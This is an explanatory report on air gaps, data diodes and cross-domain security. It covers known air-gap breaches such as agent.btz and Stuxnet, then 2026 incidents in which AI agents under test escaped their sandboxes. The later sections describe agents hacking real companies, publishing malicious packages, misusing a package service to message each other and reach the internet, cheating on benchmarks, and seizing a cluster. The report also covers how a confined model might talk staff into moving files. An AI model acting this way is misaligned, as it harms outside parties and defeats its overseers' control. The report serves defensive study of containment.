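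### Data diodes and guards

NIST's *Data Diode* defines a data diode as a device that allows data to travel only one way. The hardware itself enforces this. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the receiving side has nothing to transmit with. NIST lists "unidirectional gateway" as another name for the diode, but its separate entry, *unidirectional gateway*, describes a product that combines the one-way hardware with software.

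A data diode needs software on both sides because most network programs rely on replies. A computer sending a file normally waits for the recipient to acknowledge each part, but no acknowledgement can come back through a diode. A program on the sending side therefore acknowledges the file in the recipient's place and passes it through the diode in a form that needs no reply. A second program rebuilds the file on the far side. The sender cannot confirm through the diode that the file arrived intact.

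The diode guarantees that no data returns through it. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), this makes it harder for an attacker to use one path both to break in and to take data out. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, cites the same benefit in its manual. But a diode that lets data in doesn't inspect it, so malware and misleading documents pass as easily as anything else. It also doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes, such as a printer, a disk or a person's memory.

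Systems that have to move data in both directions commonly use two data diodes facing opposite ways. An advantage of this design is that each path can have its own checks. Together the diodes make a two-way link, so a network that has a diode isn't necessarily one-way.

A guard is a program or appliance that inspects data from one network and passes on only what conforms to a policy. If a message has a fixed format, such as a position report with a time and two coordinates, the policy can specify every field, which leaves little room to hide anything. A free-text report or a PDF leaves far more room, so operators can be less confident that the guard will catch hidden data.

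Diodes and guards are parts of a larger arrangement called a cross-domain solution. NIST's *cross domain solution* defines it as a controlled interface for access or transfer between security domains, which are networks under different security policies. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats cross-domain security as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in each flow of data, and objects to the common picture of a box between two networks that eliminates risk.

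| Barrier | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Forbidden traffic is blocked, if the rules are correct | Errors in the rules, and attacks inside permitted traffic |
| Air gap with hand-carried media | Nothing crosses the gap without a person | The contents of the disk, and careless or dishonest carriers |
| Data diode pointing inward | No data returns through the device | Everything that comes in, and every other way out |
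| Guard | Only data that fits the policy passes, if the software works | Harmful or hidden content that fits the policy |

By the US definition, a network with an automated link is not air-gapped, even if the link has a diode and a guard. Under the looser Australian guidance, a cross-domain solution maintains the gap by blocking all traffic that hasn't passed its checks. A supplier who calls a system "air-gapped" may therefore mean a room that people carry disks into or a network with a permanent, filtered connection.

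The barrier also depends on the systems that support it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers may try to disable a guard by attacking its supporting systems, including those for monitoring, timekeeping and user identity. An AI sandbox needs similar services, and its operators may not think of them as part of the boundary.

### Staff, maintenance and removable media

Australian rules require a cross-domain solution between any SECRET or TOP SECRET network and a network in a different security domain. An organisation planning one must consult the Australian Signals Directorate and follow its directions. Incoming and outgoing data must take isolated paths with independent checks, and diodes on one-way links to these networks must pass a high-assurance evaluation. The organisation must test a gateway after every configuration change and at least every six months. Assessors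 from outside the team that runs the gateway must examine it at least every 24 months.

Gateway administrators undergo employment screening and, where necessary, hold a security clearance. They get only the privileges their work requires, and the organisation divides duties so that no administrator can abuse the gateway alone. For networks that hold material marked for Australian eyes only, the administrators must be Australian nationals. Administrators manage the gateway over a path isolated from all the networks it connects, so an intruder in one of those networks cannot reach the controls.

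Maintenance needs the same care, because a technician who comes to service or patch the system may bring a laptop that was on the internet the day before. RAND's survey of attacks includes the breach of the US retailer Target, in which the attackers compromised a heating and air-conditioning contractor and then used its access to Target's network. Target's network wasn't air-gapped, but a visiting technician can expose an air-gapped network to the same risk.

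Removable media also get lost. RAND mentions a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. The stick held security patrol details and plans for protecting the Queen. Scanning a stick on its way in doesn't protect its data if it is later lost, which is a reason to encrypt it and record who has it.

Industrial operators also have to manage equipment that stays in service after its makers stop supporting it. The UK NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* asks operators to explain, in the business case for any new connection, how it would affect these obsolete products. An old controller that was an acceptable risk in isolation may be impossible to defend once a network can reach it.

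### Isolation for AI models

RAND's 2024 report applied this tradition to AI. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting a model's weights from theft. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI site, SL1 can keep out amateurs, SL3 concerns advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 is for an organisation that is the priority target of a state's cyber effort. At SL5, RAND asks for a completely isolated network with strict limits on external connections, which suggests that some connections may remain.

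RAND assumes that customers need a model to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. The weights have to be on the machines that answer customers' questions, but most uses don't require anyone to read the weights in full. A company can therefore keep the weights behind a narrow interface that lets questions and answers through.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets more specific controls for the top level. It calls for an air-gapped network with no external connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" should contain only necessary software and run only specifically permitted code. Each enclave must stay within a single facility. Traffic between facilities on the wider network must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, to guard against a flaw in either device. All the network's hardware and access points must be in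 physically protected areas built to a subset of the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms.

The standard also physically limits how much data can cross an enclave's boundary, in case every other measure fails. The limit works because weights are large. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights over a link capped at one megabit per second would take about three months of continuous transfer, which would give the operator time to notice. Larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media.

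The same link would carry a 300-kilobyte report in under three seconds. A cap on bandwidth therefore protects the weights well but does almost nothing to protect a password, a patient's record or the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines these ideas, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. They are also spread across code, documents and people's heads, so an organisation can't lock them in one enclave. The RAND researchers still think practical steps can reduce the risk substantially, and they extend the security levels to cover it.

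RAND's original levels measure how well an organisation protects a model from theft. Containment aims to limit the model's contact with the outside world, which requires many of the same controls but not all. A company could meet a demanding standard against theft and still let the model's answers reach millions of people, or give it tools that act on outside systems. The 2026 standard partly combines the two aims, since it addresses sabotage and "autonomy threats" as well as theft.

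Governments have also isolated AI models to protect the data that users give them, since an isolated service keeps classified questions away from an outside provider. Microsoft's 2024 offline GPT-4 service for US government use was an early example with a leading commercial model. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) call air-gapped AI a strategic necessity, amid concerns about privacy, security and control over data in cloud-based models.

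### What isolation costs

TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes how someone moves data into an air-gapped network by copying it to a removable device and physically carrying it across. Security fixes have to enter the same way, so the network stays exposed to a known flaw until someone brings in the fix. Isolation makes the flaw harder for outsiders to reach, but an insider, or malware on a disk, may be able to exploit software that is months out of date.

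Transfers also take staff time. A hypothetical network with 40 transfers a day, each needing half an hour of checking, approval and record-keeping, would require 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half full-time jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate expects running a cross-domain solution securely to cost significantly more than the budgets of other systems of similar scale. It says organisations often overlook expenses such as security-cleared personnel, specialist administrators, a secure supply chain, and secure transport and disposal.

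Users who find the approved route too slow may weaken the boundary by carrying data across in their own way, without scanning or logs. The Directorate advises organisations to consider whether they can avoid a new connection by using an existing one or by changing their work so that less data has to move. For an AI model, that means deciding before the disconnection which documents and software the task needs, since each item left out may require another transfer later.

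## How air gaps have been breached

Most known breaches of air-gapped networks began with a transfer across the gap. In the best-documented cases, malicious software arrived on a drive that somebody carried inside, or through a supplier or worker with legitimate access.

### Drives that staff carried across

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) detected a signal from a worm called agent.btz, which was trying to contact its maker from inside a classified US military network. The worm had infected the network that the Defense and State Departments use for secret material, and another that carries top-secret intelligence. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode for the Washington Post from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation.

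Agent.btz spread by copying itself between USB drives and computers. In the official account, *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn (2010), then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, traced the breach to an infected drive inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, he added that the drive was being used to move data from unclassified to classified networks. He said the Pentagon had not thought until then that anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

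Thumb drives were a routine way to move military data. When the Pentagon banned them in November 2008, officers in the field objected because many relied on them to download combat imagery and share reports.

Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first infected one. Nakashima describes a likely scenario in which a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. That is hard to reconcile with Lynn's account, which places the infection at a base in the Middle East. The investigators also couldn't tell how long the worm had been inside. In June 2008, four months before the NSA discovered the worm, a Finnish security company knew it was on a NATO government's military computers.

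Who made the worm is also disputed. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that some of the troops who had fought the worm doubted this. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn conceded to Shachtman that it wasn't the most capable threat, and argued that the military needed a new strategy because something so modest had compromised its network. The military was unprepared. When the head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network, it took more than a month to get an answer. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, and the ban on drives lasted until February 2010. The episode strengthened the case for US Cyber Command, which began work in May 2010.

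The worm may never have delivered anything to its maker. Nakashima's officials said they had found no evidence that it had reached a controlling computer or passed on secret documents, although an officer who took part told Shachtman that it was unclear what had got out. Shachtman points out that the classified networks had very limited connections to the public internet, so the worm had little chance to send anything back. The isolation probably kept the data from leaving, even though it had not stopped the worm from getting in. Similarly, a cached index can expose a model to a hostile page but still prevent the model from sending a reply to the attacker.

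GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats, used drives to get data out as well. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), by the security company ESET, describes two campaigns. ESET found the group's tools on computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and again in July 2021. The group then repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country with a second set of tools between May 2022 and March 2024.

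At the embassy, the malware depended on people using the same USB drive in an internet-connected computer and in an isolated one. The drive could carry information out to the attackers and bring new programs back in, so it worked as a slow two-way link. ESET thinks the aim was very likely to steal confidential files.

When ESET found the second set of tools in May 2022, it could not tell whose they were. The attackers later used a tool that resembled one already public, which led ESET to GoldenJackal and then to the earlier attack on the embassy. ESET published the connection in October 2024, about five years after its first detections at the embassy. The attacks on the European organisation continued for almost two years after ESET found the second set of tools.

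### Suppliers and insiders

Stuxnet, a sabotage worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, apparently targeted the control system of Iran's plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium. That system had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reasoned in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the worm must have crossed on a removable drive, and that the plant's staff could have carried it in without knowing.

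Later research suggested that Stuxnet reached the plant through its suppliers. The security company Kaspersky analysed more than 2,000 Stuxnet files and identified the first five organisations infected by the worm. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014) reports that all five worked in industrial control in Iran, as developers or as suppliers of materials and parts, and that one produced enrichment centrifuges. The attackers apparently expected these companies to exchange data with the plant. One copy reached the first company only hours after it was compiled, so Kaspersky doubts that a USB stick delivered it. The attackers may have needed a USB stick only for the last step, into Natanz itself.

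*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis that explains why the attackers would infect the plant's contractors first. The contractors had weaker security than the plant and would eventually carry their infected devices on site. The attackers could ignore any firewalls and data diodes guarding the plant's network, because the plant had given the contractors a way around them.

Journalists have since reported that a human agent was also involved. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic and supplied data that the worm's developers needed. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant revised that account. It named the agent as Erik van Sabben, who worked in Dubai for a company that serviced Iran's oil and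 gas industry, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. The supplier and insider accounts could both be true, because Stuxnet had several versions over several years, and they may have entered Natanz in different ways.

An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Somebody submitted a sample that year to VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus programs, but Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) says that no antivirus company understood what it was. PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies* recounts that the worm was discovered only in June 2010, after it had spread out of control to hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide.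 It had gone unrecognised for about two and a half years, until its spread far beyond the Natanz plant exposed it. If it had stayed inside the plant, it might have remained secret for much longer.

It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number at the plant. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a manufacturing fault. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. By February 2011, Albright and colleagues were more confident and called the attack's effect significant, although Iran was still adding to its stockpile, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). In 2013, Langner still considered the outcome unclear because nobody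 outside Iran knew how many controllers the worm had infected.

Operators of other industrial plants responded by putting more emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and security patches. Langner thinks they failed to understand the attack. His objection to air gaps seems right, at least regarding how the attack got in, since Natanz already had an air gap.

An insider can also breach a gap without any malware. Nakashima notes that the Pentagon's new defences did not stop someone from passing a huge quantity of documents from a classified network to WikiLeaks, which publishes secret material. The US government charged an Army intelligence analyst who had access to the network for work.

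### Seventeen toolsets in fifteen years

ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. It counted 17, produced over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All were designed for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage. They all targeted Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap.

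ESET attributes all the toolsets to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced teams, often working for states, that try to stay inside a chosen network for a long time. In its GoldenJackal report, the company explains that breaching an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. This is the best argument for air gaps in the record. Air gaps did not stop these groups, but ordinary criminals do not seem to have built tools to breach them.

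Most of the toolsets let the attackers work remotely. The attackers infected an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, and staff unknowingly carried the malware across the air gap on their drives. A few toolsets involved no connected computer, and ESET infers that in these cases the attackers had a collaborator on site.

About half of the toolsets could only send data out. Once inside, this malware carried out preset tasks, usually finding and copying files, and the attackers could not change its instructions. Most of the two-way toolsets accepted only a small set of commands. These limits came largely from the air gap, because every exchange has to wait for somebody to carry a drive across it.

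In its review, ESET counted more than ten critical Windows flaws from the previous ten years that were suited to attacks on air-gapped networks. Microsoft patched them all, but isolated networks get such patches late.

### What the record leaves out

The malware found so far is a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. Security companies find new threats largely through reports from their products on customers' machines, and air-gapped machines send no reports. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. Several of the 17 toolsets had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Three are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a sample of them in use.

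Schneier's *Entries Tagged "airgaps"* describes Ramsay, a malware toolset that gathered documents into a hidden folder on infected computers. ESET's researchers could not establish how its operators got the documents out.

ESET's result also depends on its definition, which covers only malware that sets up a covert offline channel between an isolated system and an attacker. That would exclude the WikiLeaks disclosure, or a technician who photographs a screen. The finding that all 17 used USB drives therefore applies only to that kind of malware and doesn't show how often people carry secrets out themselves.

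The sample is also small. Even if the 17 toolsets were a random sample of all those in existence, finding USB drives in every one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 16% of all toolsets using some other medium, because 0.84¹⁷ is roughly 0.05. The sample isn't random, so the true share could be higher. The finding that every toolset attacked Windows calls for the same caution, since security companies may find it harder to detect malware for less common systems.

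The larger gap in the evidence is the number of air-gapped networks that nobody breached. Without it, the record cannot give a failure rate. If K is the number of known breaches, d the fraction of breaches that anyone discovers and N the number of air-gapped networks, then

share of networks breached = K / (d × N)

assuming that each breach hit a different network. Only K is even roughly countable. Take an invented figure of 20 known breaches. If half of all breaches come to light and there are 50,000 such networks, attackers have breached 0.08% of them. If one breach in ten comes to light and there are 1,000 networks, the share is 20%. The two answers differ by a factor of 250, and the public record does not favour either.

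The record is more useful for showing which routes attackers have used successfully. ESET therefore urges defenders to block the methods that known malware has used before they worry about methods that nobody has seen in an attack.

### Signals sent by sound, light, heat and radio

The methods ESET had in mind come mostly from laboratories. Researchers have shown that software on an isolated computer can make the machine give off a faint signal that a nearby device can pick up and decode. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, is among the most prolific of these researchers. In slides for a 2018 security conference, he sorted the channels into acoustic, electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical and thermal. They are covert channels in Lampson's sense, because nobody intended a computer's noise or heat to carry messages.

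These demonstrations assume that somebody has already breached the air gap. Guri states in his slides that the attacker has a foothold in the network and wants to get data out. *Mind The Gap* (2024) describes the same sequence, in which malware gets in, perhaps through a supplier or an insider, then collects data, and only then needs a signal to send it. The attacker also needs a receiver within range, which for many protected sites means getting a device into or near the building.

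Such channels also differ widely in how much data they can carry. At an assumed 10 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 seconds to send, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years.

ESET found no actual or suspected use of such signals in any of the 17 toolsets. It mentions alleged sightings elsewhere, but no publicly analysed, peer-reviewed case. An attacker who can already get a USB drive in and out has little reason to use a slower and more fragile method, so spies have plausibly had little need for one. But a signal leaves less evidence than a drive, and air-gapped machines send no reports to security companies. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such an attack has never happened.

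### How far this applies to a confined model

Importing a corpus is a permitted transfer, like the ones that let agent.btz onto classified networks. The risk grows with the number of transfers. Suppose each import has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing in something harmful. A hospital then faces a 0.1% risk if it copies its medical articles once, and about a 31% risk if it imports new material every day for a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31).

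GoldenJackal's malware at the embassy needed the drive to return to a connected computer. The hospital can prevent this by importing its corpus on a new disk and never letting the disk leave. Malware on the disk could still do harm inside the network, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, but the attackers could not use the disk to get information out.

Suppliers pose a similar problem, because the articles, the software and the model's weights all come from other organisations, and an attacker may find one of those organisations easier to break into than the hospital. Scanning the disk helps against malware, but much less against misleading documents.

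Known air-gap breaches are a weaker comparison when the gap is meant to hold a capable model inside. In those breaches, an outside attacker had to get in, and defenders had designed the gap to keep such attackers out.

| | Malware in the known breaches | A capable model behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Outside the gap | Inside, because the operator put it there |
| Instructions | Fixed, or a few commands carried in on a drive | The model can work out new steps itself |
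| Help from outside | An attacker waiting for the data | None by default |
| Operator's awareness | Usually none for months or years | The operator knows it is there and can record what it does |

Some of these differences make confinement harder. Laboratory demonstrations of covert signals assume that hostile software is already inside the network, and an untrustworthy model meets that condition as soon as an operator runs it there. The known toolsets were also rigid, and half could not receive new instructions, whereas a capable model could respond to whatever it found.

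Other differences favour the operator. A model has no accomplice with a receiver outside the building unless somebody chooses to help it. The operator can also log every command the model runs and switch it off, whereas the Pentagon could not do this with a worm it hadn't detected. The spy cases don't show whether these advantages outweigh the model's flexibility. The 2026 incidents in which AI test environments reached the live internet are more relevant evidence.

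People are likely to matter in both settings. The embassy malware first got into an isolated computer when somebody clicked on a file disguised as a folder. It used the same trick on every victim and could not answer questions. A model that exchanges messages with its operators could give each of them a different reason to carry a file across the gap, and try another if the first failed.

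## AI test environments that reached the live internet

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of unrelated companies. Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer or an outside tester measures how well a model can hack. These evaluations usually use a "capture the flag" format, in which the tester hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on a target machine and tells the model to break in and find it. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Containment then depends mostly on the test environment. Some of these environments had internet access on purpose, some had it by mistake, and others were offline except for a support service. OpenAI has since moved its most advanced training to a stored copy of the web.

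### Live access by design

On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute began evaluating AI agents in a cyber range, a set of simulated networks. The institute gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it included no guidance on how they could use the internet.

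According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real accounts and services outside the range while looking for a way into it. One of these actions put attack code on the public internet, but the setup failed and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. The other 17 events involved another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during the institute's testing. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

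Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that, during evaluations and use by Anthropic staff, Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and rated the cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins of earlier months.

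Anthropic nevertheless ended live access for all its internal evaluations that day, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). The new rule covers evaluations, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that some of the behaviour occurred in internal use.

### Connected by mistake

Irregular is a security company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. In its tests of Claude, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew this until July, when OpenAI disclosed its own incident and Anthropic began to review its old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases below, and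 Anthropic added the fourth in September.

| Model | Runs | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of its live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
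| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet examined in depth |

The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the first three companies affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed it after about an hour.

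OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the website and operated it with credentials it had found. A similar coincidence of names had led Opus 4.7 to a real company. Meta also disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent tester misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

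Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and later restarted them under new rules, which it also asked outside testers to adopt. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution, because agents look for other routes when a target is offline. In prompts, testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement, if false, may lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

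Anthropic found no case in its own sandboxes of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### What one run in 23,500 measures

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. That figure is easy to mistake for the risk that a model with internet access will attack somebody. But the 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and Anthropic didn't establish how many of them were actually connected. If c is the connected share, then

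harmful runs per connected run = 6 / (141,006 × c)

The rate among connected runs would be 1 in 23,500 if every run had been connected, 1 in 235 if 1% had been (about 1,410 runs), and about 1 in 24 if 0.1% had been.

The review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained the fourth incident, which had taken place in January.

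Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or greater severity. This is some reassurance that Anthropic didn't miss a large number of break-ins, although it depends on a Claude model's review. Dividing the seven harmful runs by 481 million gives about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure. The rate is lower because Anthropic counted many more records in which an attack was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer.

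Four of the seven runs repeated the same test against the same company, so the seven are not all independent. The count includes only serious break-ins by models without their usual safeguards.

Anthropic measured more directly what models do when the network boundary is open by simulating the Mythos 5 incident, with a misconfigured environment and no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary connected run, because Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke such behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

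The probability of a break-in is the probability that the test environment can reach the internet multiplied by the probability that the model does harm if it can. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 combines the two. Isolation lowers only the first, so its benefit depends on how often supposedly sealed environments can reach the internet. No developer has published that rate.

### Offline except for a support service

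OpenAI's July incident began in environments without direct internet access. For many training and test tasks, the company ran agents in sandboxes that could reach Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own servers that many sandboxes shared. Artifactory could contact the internet to download packages, and Lampson's rule allows a package mirror like this only if the operator has good grounds to trust it.

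OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, starting in May, agents in training runs misused this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and were exchanging messages again.

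Agents that were stuck on a difficult hacking benchmark then searched for its answers on outside services. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for the company's messaging system. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained full control of a research computing cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

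OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run, strengthened its sandboxes and expanded automated monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It designed the new network controls so that attackers could not reach the internet by compromising a single supporting service.

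Another support service failed on 20 September. Constantin reports that a badly configured DNS server, which translates website names into numerical addresses, let an in-house model get online during a training run. She mentions no harm to outside systems. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. In August it was still moving work to the new controls, so the failure may reflect an incomplete rollout rather than a flaw in their design. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

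### Configuration, alignment or both

Anthropic changed its explanation of the Irregular incidents within six weeks. On 30 July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The models had been told they had no internet access and should capture the flag, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. On 31 August Anthropic attributed the incidents to failures of both operational security and alignment. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

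Experiments on the records had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the run, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

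In July, Anthropic gave as one reason for optimism that its newest model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. When researchers re-ran that episode using the same method, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the harm.

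Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is almost certainly right, but it doesn't establish what caused the models' behaviour. The UK institute deliberately connected its test to the internet and listed forbidden systems in the prompt, and agents still went out of bounds, so this kind of behaviour can occur without a misconfiguration. However, the institute identified its lack of instructions about internet use as a possible cause.

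A simple configuration error explains even less of OpenAI's July incident, because the agents had to defeat controls to get out. OpenAI identifies four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded agents for probing their environment for ways to cheat.

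Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, which supports the idea that flawed training contributes to such behavior.

The evidence suggests that both causes matter. Outside systems were harmed only where some connection existed, but the models' persistence affects how long a boundary with a hidden flaw will hold. Suppose each run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. Over 50,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A model that gives up when it meets an obstacle would have a much lower chance per run. In July the risk was higher than this calculation suggests, because agents that found a way out told the others.

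### A package store that only people can fill

The July incident is a strong argument for a stricter package store that agents can read but not change, that has no internet connection, and that people fill with packages they have checked. Agents could leave messages in OpenAI's service because they could write to it, and they could reach the internet through it because it could contact outside sites. The stricter store would prevent both. Agents got around the July repairs to the existing service almost immediately. Removing the connection would also protect against flaws that nobody has found and so nobody can repair.

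A read-only setting in the store's software would not be enough, because agents obtained administrator rights over OpenAI's service and could have changed such a setting. It would be safer to keep the packages on storage that the serving machine physically cannot alter. New packages could arrive on disks or through a data diode that only lets data in.

Having people fill the store also adds a delay, which can keep out malicious packages. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, during which 15 systems installed it. A store whose staff waited a day before copying new packages would have avoided it. Slower-acting malware could still get in, just as malware has crossed air gaps on drives that staff carried.

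The stricter store would make agents wait whenever they needed a package that nobody had anticipated. It would also leave other shared services untouched, so it would not have prevented the DNS failure in September. OpenAI's August changes addressed this wider problem by removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment.

### An offline copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new approach. Constantin reports that OpenAI has removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models, which now browse and search a cached copy of the web. OpenAI believes such training should stay offline until better safeguards exist.

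The cached copy lets a model practise web research without contacting any website, which removes one reason for keeping a live connection. It doesn't necessarily prevent cheating, because it may include pages that contain the answers. OpenAI says most cheating in training consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites.

The environment is not air-gapped. OpenAI says full isolation isn't possible yet because tests need some outside links to run and staff need them to monitor the tests. Similar support links failed in July and September, so the new arrangement's security depends on how well OpenAI protects the ones that remain.

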